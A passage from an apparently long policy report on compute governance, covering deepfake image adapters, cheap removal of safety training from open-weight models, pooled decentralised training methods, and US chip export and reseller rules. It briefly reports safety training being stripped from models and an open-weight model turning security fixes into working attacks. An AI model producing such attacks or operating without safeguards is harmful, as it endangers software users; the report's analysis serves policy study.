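The best-documented misuse involves image models. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 paper by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 versions of image models that users had tagged "Celebrity" on the model-sharing site Civitai. These had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Almost all were meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person, and about 80% were LoRA adapters.

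Hawkins and colleagues also checked about 15,000 versions of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They identified 2,083 that depicted real people, and 96% of those depicted women. They found no sign that any of these people had consented. Many models had tags or descriptions that suggested sexual use, despite the sites' rules. Some of the people were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

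These adapters need little hardware. Guides and model descriptions the researchers reviewed mentioned as few as 20 pictures, 24 gigabytes of VRAM and 15 minutes of training. The researchers did not test this, and some popular models used about 200 pictures. But if 15 minutes is typical, one gaming card running for a year could have trained all 34,439 models.

A few people made many of the models. The 2,804 uploaders averaged 12 models each, but about half uploaded only one, and one uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues therefore suggested that sites could reduce the supply by banning the most active users and requiring proof of consent. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after the study's data ended, but anyone who had already downloaded the models could keep using them.

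Download counts do not show how many abusive images people made. Someone could download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. The study also missed models that people share privately.

Many people who make such images don't need a GPU, because websites will make them on request. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied 31 of these sites and found they received a combined 21 million visits a month, according to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*.

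Users can also cheaply remove the safety training from open-weight language models, as in the Llama 2 experiment described earlier. Some dangerous uses don't require further training. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

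## Can scattered GPUs be pooled to train a large model?

Several groups have trained language models with billions of parameters on GPUs in different places, linked by the ordinary internet. The largest of these models, Covenant-72B, took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 200 to 1,000 times less than a frontier model. Covenant-72B was trained on data-centre GPUs. The best test of gaming cards so far, the training of Pluralis-8B, took about 6% as much computing.

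### Why is the internet too slow for ordinary training?

Exchanging adjustments after every training step is impractical over a home connection. For a 10-billion-parameter model, each exchange is 20 gigabytes and takes about 27 minutes at 100 megabits per second, whereas GPUs in a data centre update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Training a model of this size can take 60,000 steps, so the transfers alone would take three years.

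Home connections are often slower still, especially for uploads. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. It calculates that at that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) by the standard method would take about 5,000 years. A group willing to spend ten minutes on each data exchange could train a model with at most 600 million parameters.

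Ordinary training software also stops when a machine drops out. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days even though it ran on data-centre GPUs. Volunteers' machines come and go much more often. Universities and small firms that want to pool their GPUs also have to deal with firewalls and incompatible software, according to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026).

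### Sending updates less often

DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, lets each site train alone for many steps before it contacts the others. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps and ends with slightly different parameters, θᵣ.
3. Each site sends the difference, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, to the others.
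4. Every site calculates the same new starting point, θ − α × (the average of all the Δᵣ), and the cycle begins again.

The factor α controls how far the shared model moves. If α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models.

According to Epoch AI, Douillard and colleagues found that sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The 10-billion-parameter example would then need 120 exchanges instead of 60,000, and the transfers would take about two days in total.

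Training becomes less efficient as sites are added, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to train an equally good model. Nobody has tested DiLoCo at anything like that size, so the true penalty could be quite different.

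Sites can also compress what they send by rounding each number to fewer bits or sending only the largest changes. Covenant-72B used both techniques (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The software divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Each site also saved what it had left out and added most of it to its next update, so that small but persistent changes would eventually be sent.

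Lidin and colleagues report that their training run across 20 sites spent about 70 seconds communicating after every 20 minutes of training, which kept the GPUs busy 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the company Prime Intellect, spent about 8 minutes communicating after every 38 minutes of training, although its model was a seventh of the size.

The 70 seconds seems too short for the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give, which are at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes by the arithmetic above, so a site would need more than two minutes to upload its own update and about ten minutes to download the other 19. The sites probably had faster connections. At the stated speeds, the method would still work, but the GPUs would be idle more than a third of the time.

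### Splitting one model across machines

DiLoCo is of little use to someone with a single gaming card, because every site has to hold a full copy of the model. Training a 10-billion-parameter model with the recipe described earlier takes about 160 gigabytes of memory, the combined capacity of five RTX 5090s.

The start-up Pluralis Research instead divides the model's layers among machines. The first machine runs the text through its layers and sends the intermediate results to the next. After the last machine calculates the error, the machines pass corrections back in reverse order. Pluralis-8B had 32 layers split into seven stages. Each middle stage had only four layers, so a card with 24 gigabytes of VRAM could handle such a stage with help from the computer's ordinary memory.

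The drawback is that the machines have to exchange data for every piece of text they process. For one 4,096-token sequence in Pluralis-8B, the uncompressed intermediate results total 671 megabits. Sending them at 200 megabits per second would take 3.4 seconds, while a typical machine in the middle stages needed only about 0.3 seconds for the arithmetic.

Avraham and colleagues reduced this traffic 100-fold by changing the model's design. Normally, each layer updates a list of 5,120 numbers for each token by adding its results to them. In Pluralis-8B, those additions can vary in only about 51 independent directions. A machine therefore sends about 51 numbers per token, and the next machine can use them to rebuild all 5,120 exactly. The restriction leaves the model with 8.6 billion adjustable parameters instead of about 12 billion.

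Each stage also ran on several machines at once. To keep their copies of the layers similar, the machines averaged a different 5% of the parameters in the background every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

Splitting a model across machines works better when the model is larger. Doubling the length of the list of numbers that machines exchange doubles the data sent but roughly quadruples the arithmetic, so the GPUs spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

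### What have the main runs produced?

The table lists the main runs that trained a model from scratch. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. Lidin and colleagues ran the test on the first three models. The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the 6 × parameters × tokens rule.

| Run | Parameters and tokens | FLOP | Hardware | Result |
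|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion; 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion; 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Machines from approved contributors | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 sites at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion; 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 105 machines at a time, with gaming, workstation and data-centre cards | Training error close to a data-centre run's |

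INTELLECT-1 did about as well as expected for the amount of computing used to train it. On Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale, it is level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which took a similar amount of computing. Nous Research's Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, but Lidin and colleagues tested a version from its first training run, while the project was still under way.

Covenant-72B is the strongest result. It scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on MMLU (67.1% to 65.6%), but about four points lower on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense. Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and was trained on almost twice as many tokens, while Covenant-72B had newer training data, so the comparison can't isolate any loss in performance from training over the internet.

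Covenant-72B was open to anyone with suitable hardware, and at least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run. To guard against bad or copied work, software tested whether each participant's update reduced the model's error on a small sample of text, and whether it did so more on the participant's assigned text than on other text.

But "suitable hardware" meant at least one of the eight-GPU servers that most small developers cannot afford. The GPUs inside each server had fast direct links, and only the traffic between servers used the internet. INTELLECT-1 used the same arrangement, with H100s. Both runs are good evidence that small data centres can train a model together, but weak evidence that gaming cards can. Renting enough H100s to match Covenant-72B's computing would cost about $2.2 million at the cluster price given earlier.

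### How much did gaming cards contribute to Pluralis-8B?

Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B for 40 days in May and June 2026. It had already used volunteers' machines to train Node0, a model with 7.5 billion parameters. During Node0's training, the machines had to finish exchanging adjustments before every step. That delay could have limited the Pluralis-8B run, so Pluralis switched to averaging in the background.

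The system handled unreliable machines well. Outside contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, with about 60 connected at once. When many left together around step 40,000, the training error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps. For each unit of peak speed, the network processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 cluster training a similar model. Its combined peak speed equaled that of about 40 H100s, so a cluster that size could have done the job in about 25 days.

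Avraham and colleagues describe the contributors' machines as mostly consumer hardware. RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s made up 55% of the 330 machines that took part, but by late June they were about 40% of the connected machines. The most common card by then was the L40S, a data-centre GPU. The rest were mainly workstation cards, which have more memory and cost more than gaming cards.

Pluralis also supplied 44 machines of its own. Only Pluralis's machines ran the first and last stages, which together had 30% of the network's peak speed. Its machines there averaged 504 trillion operations per second, more than twice the speed of an RTX 5090. If its other 20 machines were equally fast, Pluralis provided over half of the network's peak speed and gaming cards provided about an eighth.

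Most of the contributors' machines were probably not home computers either. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, while a gaming computer usually has 16 to 64. Even the 80-gigabyte minimum for joining would exclude most gaming computers. Many of the gaming cards were probably in servers, perhaps rented ones.

The effect on quality is also uncertain. Pluralis-8B's training error was slightly higher than that of a comparison model trained in a data centre, though the comparison covered only the first 27,000 of Pluralis-8B's 60,000 steps. Both models used the same compressed design, so the comparison shows the effect of slow and unreliable machines but not of compression. Avraham and colleagues found that compression did no harm in experiments on models with one billion parameters, but it could harm larger models.

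The run also showed that such a network is hard to expand. The last stage was the slowest, but Pluralis didn't add machines to it because extra copies of those layers might have drifted apart and slowed learning. Computers at 612 internet addresses tried to join, and two thirds of those addresses never got in. Interest was high for an experiment, but 612 is small compared with the roughly four million gaming cards that have enough memory.

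### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating attempts at a task, which each machine can do alone. The machines can also use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they can keep working while the latest version downloads.

INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run by Prime Intellect, used more than 800 machines to generate attempts at problems for training a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, these machines did about four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model. The model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a participant would need several gaming cards or a compressed version of the model.

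In later tests, INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though it is unclear whether scattered training was the cause. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the model's larger successor, in a single cluster.

### Could BlockTrain make gaming cards enough?

Another proposal, *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026), would reduce the communication between parts of a model by dividing it into blocks that can each learn separately. In ordinary training, the first layers cannot adjust until the error signal has passed back through all the later ones.

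Each block receives a blurred version of the correct answer and learns to sharpen it. The first blocks work on heavily blurred answers and later blocks on clearer ones. A machine can therefore train one block without holding the rest of the model or waiting for another machine's error signal. When the finished model runs, it starts from random noise and applies the blocks in sequence to sharpen it into text.

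Toth and Oprisa present this as a way for consumer GPUs to help train models too large for any one of them, but their experiments used much smaller models. The main one learned to predict individual bytes of text from Wikipedia articles. It had 12 layers and, judging by its dimensions, about 40 million parameters, which is over 200 times fewer than Pluralis-8B and few enough for any modern gaming card to train the whole model.

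On that small task, the method almost matched ordinary training when tested on one GPU, with an error of 1.36 compared with about 1.32. When six workers shared the training on a server with A100s, the error was 1.39, but in a longer-distance test over the public internet it was 1.81. Toth and Oprisa also mention a model size of 75.8 billion parameters, but that figure is for running a model across several machines, not training one.

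Toth and Oprisa trained a model with three blocks, so training one block at a time should save about two thirds of the memory. They compare 0.2 gigabytes of training data for one block with 100 gigabytes for a "full stack", a 500-fold difference, but the 100-gigabyte figure seems to describe a much larger model.

Larger savings would require smaller blocks, which did worse. In short runs with a 12-layer model, three blocks of four layers reached an error of 2.20, while 12 single-layer blocks reached 2.73. Quality also depended on updates arriving on time. In a simulated network, the results matched ordinary synchronised training when 86% of updates met the deadline but got much worse below about 60%. BlockTrain may still work for large models, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

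### How far behind the frontier are pooled runs?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled training runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander similarly put the largest successful run at about 0.1% of frontier scale in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and added that even this run had used expensive AI chips.

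The gap may be smaller than that. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations, which is about 200 times as much computing as Covenant-72B used. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high, and estimates for other companies' models could be too high as well.

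Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, was roughly as good as a model from almost three years earlier. Computing power is only part of the difference between it and leading companies' models, because those companies also have better data and training methods.

Whether pooled training is catching up with frontier models depends on the starting date. Epoch AI found that the largest pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But much of that growth came when the runs were tiny. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the largest run grew eightfold, or about fivefold a year, which would leave the gap unchanged.

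Epoch AI thinks slow connections will not limit pooled training soon, because developers have not yet combined all the available techniques. It expects the main constraint to be finding enough hardware. To gauge what volunteers might provide, it uses Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on people's computers and performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A network that fast could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU's main threshold. Kryś, Sharma and Egan caution in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that such figures don't translate directly to AI, because training is a very different kind of work.

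Pluralis-8B is a more direct comparison. At the speed it achieved, reaching 10^25 FLOP in three months would take about 15,000 similar machines, and 10^26 would take about 150,000. Enough cards exist, but their owners would have to keep them running day and night. A network over 140 times larger would also have to be just as efficient, which seems unlikely given the trouble with adding machines to the last stage.

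Alexander cites a more pessimistic estimate from Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander argues that nobody could organise that in secret.

### Is pooled training a problem for governments?

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation connects data centres in different places. In decentralised training, many separate owners contribute hardware and no central organisation coordinates the work.

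Distributed training mainly helps large companies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Sites that large would still be easy for governments to find.

Decentralised training worries Kryś and colleagues more. Governments can currently limit large-scale use of even an open-weight model, because running it for many users takes a data centre, which governments can find. A network with no operator would have no off switch and no obvious person to hold responsible. Decentralised training methods also make it harder for any one cloud company to tell how large a customer's training run is. Kryś and colleagues think this makes customer screening and monitoring more urgent.

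They also see benefits. Hospitals or companies could train a model together without sharing their private data, and smaller developers could jointly own models instead of depending on a few large companies. They therefore don't take a position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall.

Much of the case against alarm is about cost. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the main start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total, enough to buy about 5,000 H100s at 2024 prices with nothing left for electricity or staff. Large cloud companies can also adopt any new method that works, and they have far more GPUs to use it on. Kryś and colleagues accept this, and expect those companies to keep their lead and export controls to remain useful.

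The runs so far have also had obvious points of control. Pluralis used a central server to approve each machine and give it a credential that expired unless the company renewed it. It also ran machines in every stage and saved a copy of the model every 500 steps, so a government that wanted to stop the run would have known to contact Pluralis. Covenant-72B used a blockchain to coordinate its participants, but they exchanged updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, though some developers were aiming for that.

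For now, small developers have little practical reason to pool their GPUs for pretraining, since they can start from a free model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which took about 23 times as much computing to train as Pluralis-8B. That would change if companies stopped releasing open-weight models, and Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training would matter most in that case. Alexander thinks companies could stop by 2030, because recent open-weight models already cost more than $100 million to train. Even then, developers could fine-tune the models they had already downloaded.

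## Can chip sellers and resellers be made to check their buyers?

US law rarely requires sellers to identify GPU buyers in the United States. Export law is much stricter. Since January 2026, some licences to sell chips to China have depended partly on how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. Nvidia and its distributors have reportedly begun to make similar demands of neoclouds. These demands work because new chips are scarce and come from very few suppliers, which is seldom true of used ones.

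### What does the law require at each sale?

Nvidia sells many of its data-centre GPUs through server makers and distributors, which supply the cloud companies. A cloud company may later sell its old chips to a reseller, and eventually one individual may sell a chip to another.

| Sale | Buyer in the United States | Buyer abroad |
|---|---|---|
| By the maker | No licence; contracts and credit checks usually identify the buyer | Licence for advanced chips going to restricted countries |
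| By a distributor | No licence; the maker's contract may require checks | Same licence rules, plus any conditions the maker sets |
| By a business reseller | No licence; must report large cash payments | Same licence rules, even for used chips |
| Between individuals | No licence and usually no records | Same licence rules, which many individuals probably don't know |

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, apply based on the chip and its destination, whoever the seller is. A hobbyist who sends an H100 to China needs a licence just as Nvidia does. The rules still apply after a chip leaves the United States. If a company in Singapore sells an American-designed AI chip to a buyer in China, that sale is a re-export and can require a US licence even though neither party is American.

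Two other laws affect domestic sales. A business that receives more than $10,000 in cash must report the payer's name, address and taxpayer number to the government. Sanctions forbid Americans from dealing with anyone on the Treasury's list of blocked persons, even in a private sale. Neither law requires the seller to ask what the buyer will do with a GPU.

### When is a seller responsible for what the buyer does?

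A domestic sale can break export law if the seller knows that the buyer plans to export the chip illegally. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A seller who suspects a buyer therefore can't escape liability by not asking questions.

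But under BIS guidance, exporters have no duty to investigate a customer's statements unless a specific rule requires it or they notice a warning sign, or "red flag", such as a buyer whose business has no obvious use for the product. An exporter who notices one has to look into it before going ahead. In May 2025 BIS added red flags for AI chips, including doubts about whether a data centre has enough power to run them.

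This approach suits large orders. Five hundred H100s draw 350 kilowatts before cooling, so a distributor can reasonably ask a small company where it will install them. A single gaming card can run in almost any home or office, and an individual selling one online would see few possible warning signs.

The penalties also put more pressure on exporters than on domestic sellers. BIS can fine a company for exporting without a required licence, even by honest mistake. The maximum fine is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A domestic seller is mainly at risk if it knew about the buyer's plans, so it has less reason to collect information about its buyers.

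### Can a seller make its buyer check customers?

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a way to pass customer screening down the supply chain. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chip exports to China and Macau. BIS now considers each application individually if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

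The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200, like the H100, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,840. The B200's TPP is about 36,000, which is above the limit.

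Several of the conditions concern people the exporter may never deal with directly:

- **Screening.** The exporter has to obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and submit it to BIS.
- **Remote users.** The exporter must list any intended rental customers in China, Russia and six other places, or with parent companies there.
- **Trained models.** If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that it won't pass on models trained on the chips to users missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees.

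The law firm Mayer Brown describes these duties as part of a wider trend towards more checking by exporters. Its *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) includes distributors among the companies that should pay attention and suggests that BIS may issue clarifications for third-party resellers.

The easier treatment applies only to direct exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence if another country's reseller wants to send the same chips to China, or if a Chinese company that bought them legally wants to transfer them to another company in China.

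The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, doubts that the conditions will work. Its paper *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) argues that chips can easily change hands once they are inside China, and that it is almost impossible to stop banned users from renting them remotely. The rule relies on companies such as Alibaba to screen and report their customers, even when the Chinese government doesn't want them to, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services.

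This objection is strongest for China, because a cloud company in a country that cooperates with US enforcement would have less reason to ignore its promises. But wherever the exporter is, a written description of a screening procedure does not show that anyone follows it. BIS says it will routinely check the accuracy of exporters' statements. According to Mayer Brown, BIS's 2026 budget was due to include at least $10 million for enforcing restrictions on who may use advanced chips and for what.

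The number of applications is manageable. BIS expected about 100 more a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in a form, but not to investigate a cloud company's customers. A small number of large exporters can do this work even if it takes weeks, but a dealer who sells one used chip at a time probably can't.

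### Why do neoclouds accept Nvidia's demands?

Nvidia has reportedly gone further than the January rule by asking for customer information outside the Chinese market. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report by The Information that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers and the capacity each one needs before Nvidia decides how many GPUs they will get. Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements.

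Some companies that sell Nvidia's chips told neoclouds that they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report described by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. CNBC relied on two unnamed people. Nvidia's own stated limit was looser, since it refused to supply neoclouds only if they rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms.

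The sellers acted after the November rule on remote access took effect. That rule requires a licence only above a certain amount of computing power, so their ban goes further than the law. They may prefer a complete ban because a distributor can't easily monitor how much capacity a neocloud rents to each customer. It is also simpler to write into a contract and leaves less room for argument about what the seller knew.

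While Nvidia's chips are scarce, neoclouds have little choice but to name their customers if Nvidia asks. They need the next delivery to grow, and a company that refuses can lose its place in the queue to one that agrees. Some also depend on Nvidia for financial support. Faisal reports that Nvidia has disclosed up to $32 billion in potential purchasing commitments to neoclouds, which take effect only if the neocloud meets several conditions, including getting Nvidia's approval.

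Nvidia also has commercial reasons to want customer lists, which can help it tell real demand from speculative orders and direct chips to companies that will install them quickly. A list made for that purpose might show that a start-up exists and needs 200 GPUs, but not what it plans to train. The list may also go out of date as soon as the neocloud signs a new customer.

### What happens to this leverage after a resale?

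The remote-access rule has pushed many new chips onto the resale market. Thousands of Nvidia B300s have gone up for sale since it took effect, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, according to Stan. Their owners are now looking for other buyers, including in the United States. Export law still applies to these sales, but an owner who needs to sell quickly has less reason than Nvidia to ask for a list of the buyer's customers.

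Nvidia's threat also matters less to someone buying used chips. A neocloud that plans to order thousands of new GPUs next year will want to stay on good terms with Nvidia, but a company that buys one batch of old A100s and never needs a new chip has much less to lose. It can also go to another seller if the first one asks too many questions, whereas all new Nvidia chips come from Nvidia.

Some contracts extend control beyond the first sale. The loan agreements described earlier stop some large AI cloud companies from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Nvidia could also make its warranty or technical support depend on who owns a chip, but many used chips have no warranty, and their buyers manage without one.

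The leverage over new chips could weaken as well. There were signs of a surplus in late November, and B300 rental prices had fallen about 7% in a month. If supply overtakes demand, distributors will have to compete for customers and may be less willing to turn them away. A legal duty on every seller to check buyers would last longer than a policy that depends on a shortage.

### What do prosecutions show?

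Several US criminal cases since 2025 have involved small companies that traded in AI chips. In August 2025 the Justice Department announced the arrest of two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California. Prosecutors charged them with violating the Export Control Reform Act by sending advanced GPUs to China without licences.

In December 2025 the department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At 2024 prices, that sum would buy more than 5,000 H100s, enough to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold in about three months. Hao Global was very small, and an order of that size from such a company should prompt questions from any supplier.

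Requiring sellers to check their buyers achieves little if the seller is part of the smuggling scheme, as prosecutors alleged in a Florida case. In November 2025 they charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, including one who ran an Alabama electronics company that allegedly supplied the GPUs. They alleged that 400 A100s had reached China and that investigators had stopped later shipments of newer chips. If the allegation about the company is true, the company's own supplier would have had to do the checking.

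Chips may be diverted at large companies too. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

All four cases concern exports to China. They provide little evidence of how often domestic sellers supply people who want to misuse AI, since selling a GPU to such a person is not an export offence. They also don't measure how common illegal exports are, because they include only those that investigators found.

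### Would the Chip Security Act affect resellers?

The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up somewhere they aren't allowed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of its sponsor, Congressman Bill Huizenga. It has not become law. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

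Its chances improved in early December. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the final defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

In June, the sponsor, Huizenga, proposed adding a version to the House defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to issue requirements. The department could choose among methods such as regular inspections, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks over the internet.

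In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The result may show that a chip is still in the right region, but it does not identify the owner, so a chip resold to a nearby company would still pass.

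Another clause, which matters more for resellers, would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require anyone involved in selling or distributing the chip to supply that information. The clause covers re-exports and transfers within foreign countries as well as first exports, so it could apply to used data-centre chips. But the amendment does not direct Commerce to apply any requirements to chips inside the United States, or to require tracking for exports of products not designed or marketed for AI data centres. A domestic reseller of used H100s would therefore probably have no new duties until it exported one.

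The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America. The representatives did not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

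Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, raises different objections to the version the committee approved. Rehman, who says they have no legal experience, argues that inspectors should arrive at random times because regular visits give owners time to prepare, and that the record of chips and users should be compulsory. A compulsory record would matter most for resale, since a record that omits later owners is of little use once a chip changes hands.

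### Would rewards for whistleblowers help?

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, and the House then held it at the desk, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also approved a bill with the same name, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation to Counter CCP*.

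The Senate's text, published by congress.wiki (2026), would make resellers who ignore the existing rules more likely to get caught, by rewarding people who report violations. It would not require resellers to screen customers or keep new records. Someone whose information leads to a fine would receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected, or $100,000 to $300,000 of a $1 million fine. Foreign citizens could also claim the reward. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and employers could not punish workers for making one.

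Rewarding informants could work well at a distributor with hundreds of employees, any of whom might notice a suspicious order. A reseller with two employees has fewer potential informants, although a competitor or shipping company could also report it. Informants also get a reward only if the government collects the fine, and a small company with no assets might never pay it.

### How do other resale markets check people?

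Governments already require identity checks for some goods that pass through many hands. The table compares four US examples.

| Market | Whom the law checks | Who does the checking | Serial numbers | Evidence on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online marketplaces | High-volume sellers | The marketplace | Not required | Few enforcement cases; no published rate |
| Pawnshops | People who bring in goods | Roughly 10,000 shops | Shops usually record them | Police can inspect records; no national rate |
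| Scrap metal | People who bring in metal | Thousands of dealers | Rare | Little reliable US data |
| Guns | Buyers | More than 50,000 licensed dealers | Nearly all modern guns | Many private buyers go unchecked |

The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires online marketplaces to verify the identity, bank account and tax number of high-volume sellers. A seller qualifies after making at least 200 sales totaling $5,000 or more within a year. Regulators can supervise the marketplaces without contacting every seller, which makes the law easier to enforce. In September 2025 the shopping site Temu agreed to pay $2 million to settle allegations that it had broken the law.

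As it stands, the act would do little about used GPUs. It covers only new or unused consumer products, and it checks sellers, whereas the main concern in AI policy is buyers. Its threshold also depends on the number of sales, so it would cover someone who sold 200 phone cases for $25 each but not a dealer who sold 150 H100s for $3 million. A threshold based on computing power would work better for AI chips.

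Pawnshops and scrap dealers show that small businesses can keep identity records. State laws generally require them to record who brought in an item, and many pawnshops send their records to the police electronically. These laws aim to catch thieves, so they focus on the person selling to the shop. The best evidence on scrap metal comes from England and Wales, where police introduced identity checks in 2012 and Parliament tightened the rules for dealers in 2013. Recorded metal theft more than halved within two years. Metal prices were falling at the time, but Kirchmaier and colleagues, in *Prices, Policing and Policy* (2020), found that policing also contributed.

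Gun sales are the closest comparison, because the law requires some sellers to check buyers and guns carry serial numbers. Licensed dealers must run a background check, but federal law does not require one for most private sales. Miller, Hepburn and Azrael surveyed American gun owners in 2015 and found that half of those who had recently bought from a private seller had done so without a background check. The share was 26% in states that regulated private sales and 57% in other states. The answers were self-reported, but they suggest that a legal duty can make checks more common in private sales, though not universal.

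GPUs also have serial numbers, and software can usually read a unique identifier from the chip. But nobody keeps a register of GPU owners. US states keep registers for cars, and these work even for private sales because a buyer needs to register the car to drive it legally. A GPU runs without registration, so neither the buyer nor the seller has a similar reason to report the sale.

Requiring business resellers to check their buyers would cover much more computing power per check than requiring individuals to do so. The 9,600 A100s listed on eBay in October amount to about 3,000 H100-equivalents, and a single buyer could have bought them all. Covering the same computing power in private sales of high-end gaming cards would take about 20,000 checks.

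## Can rental brokers be made to check their customers?

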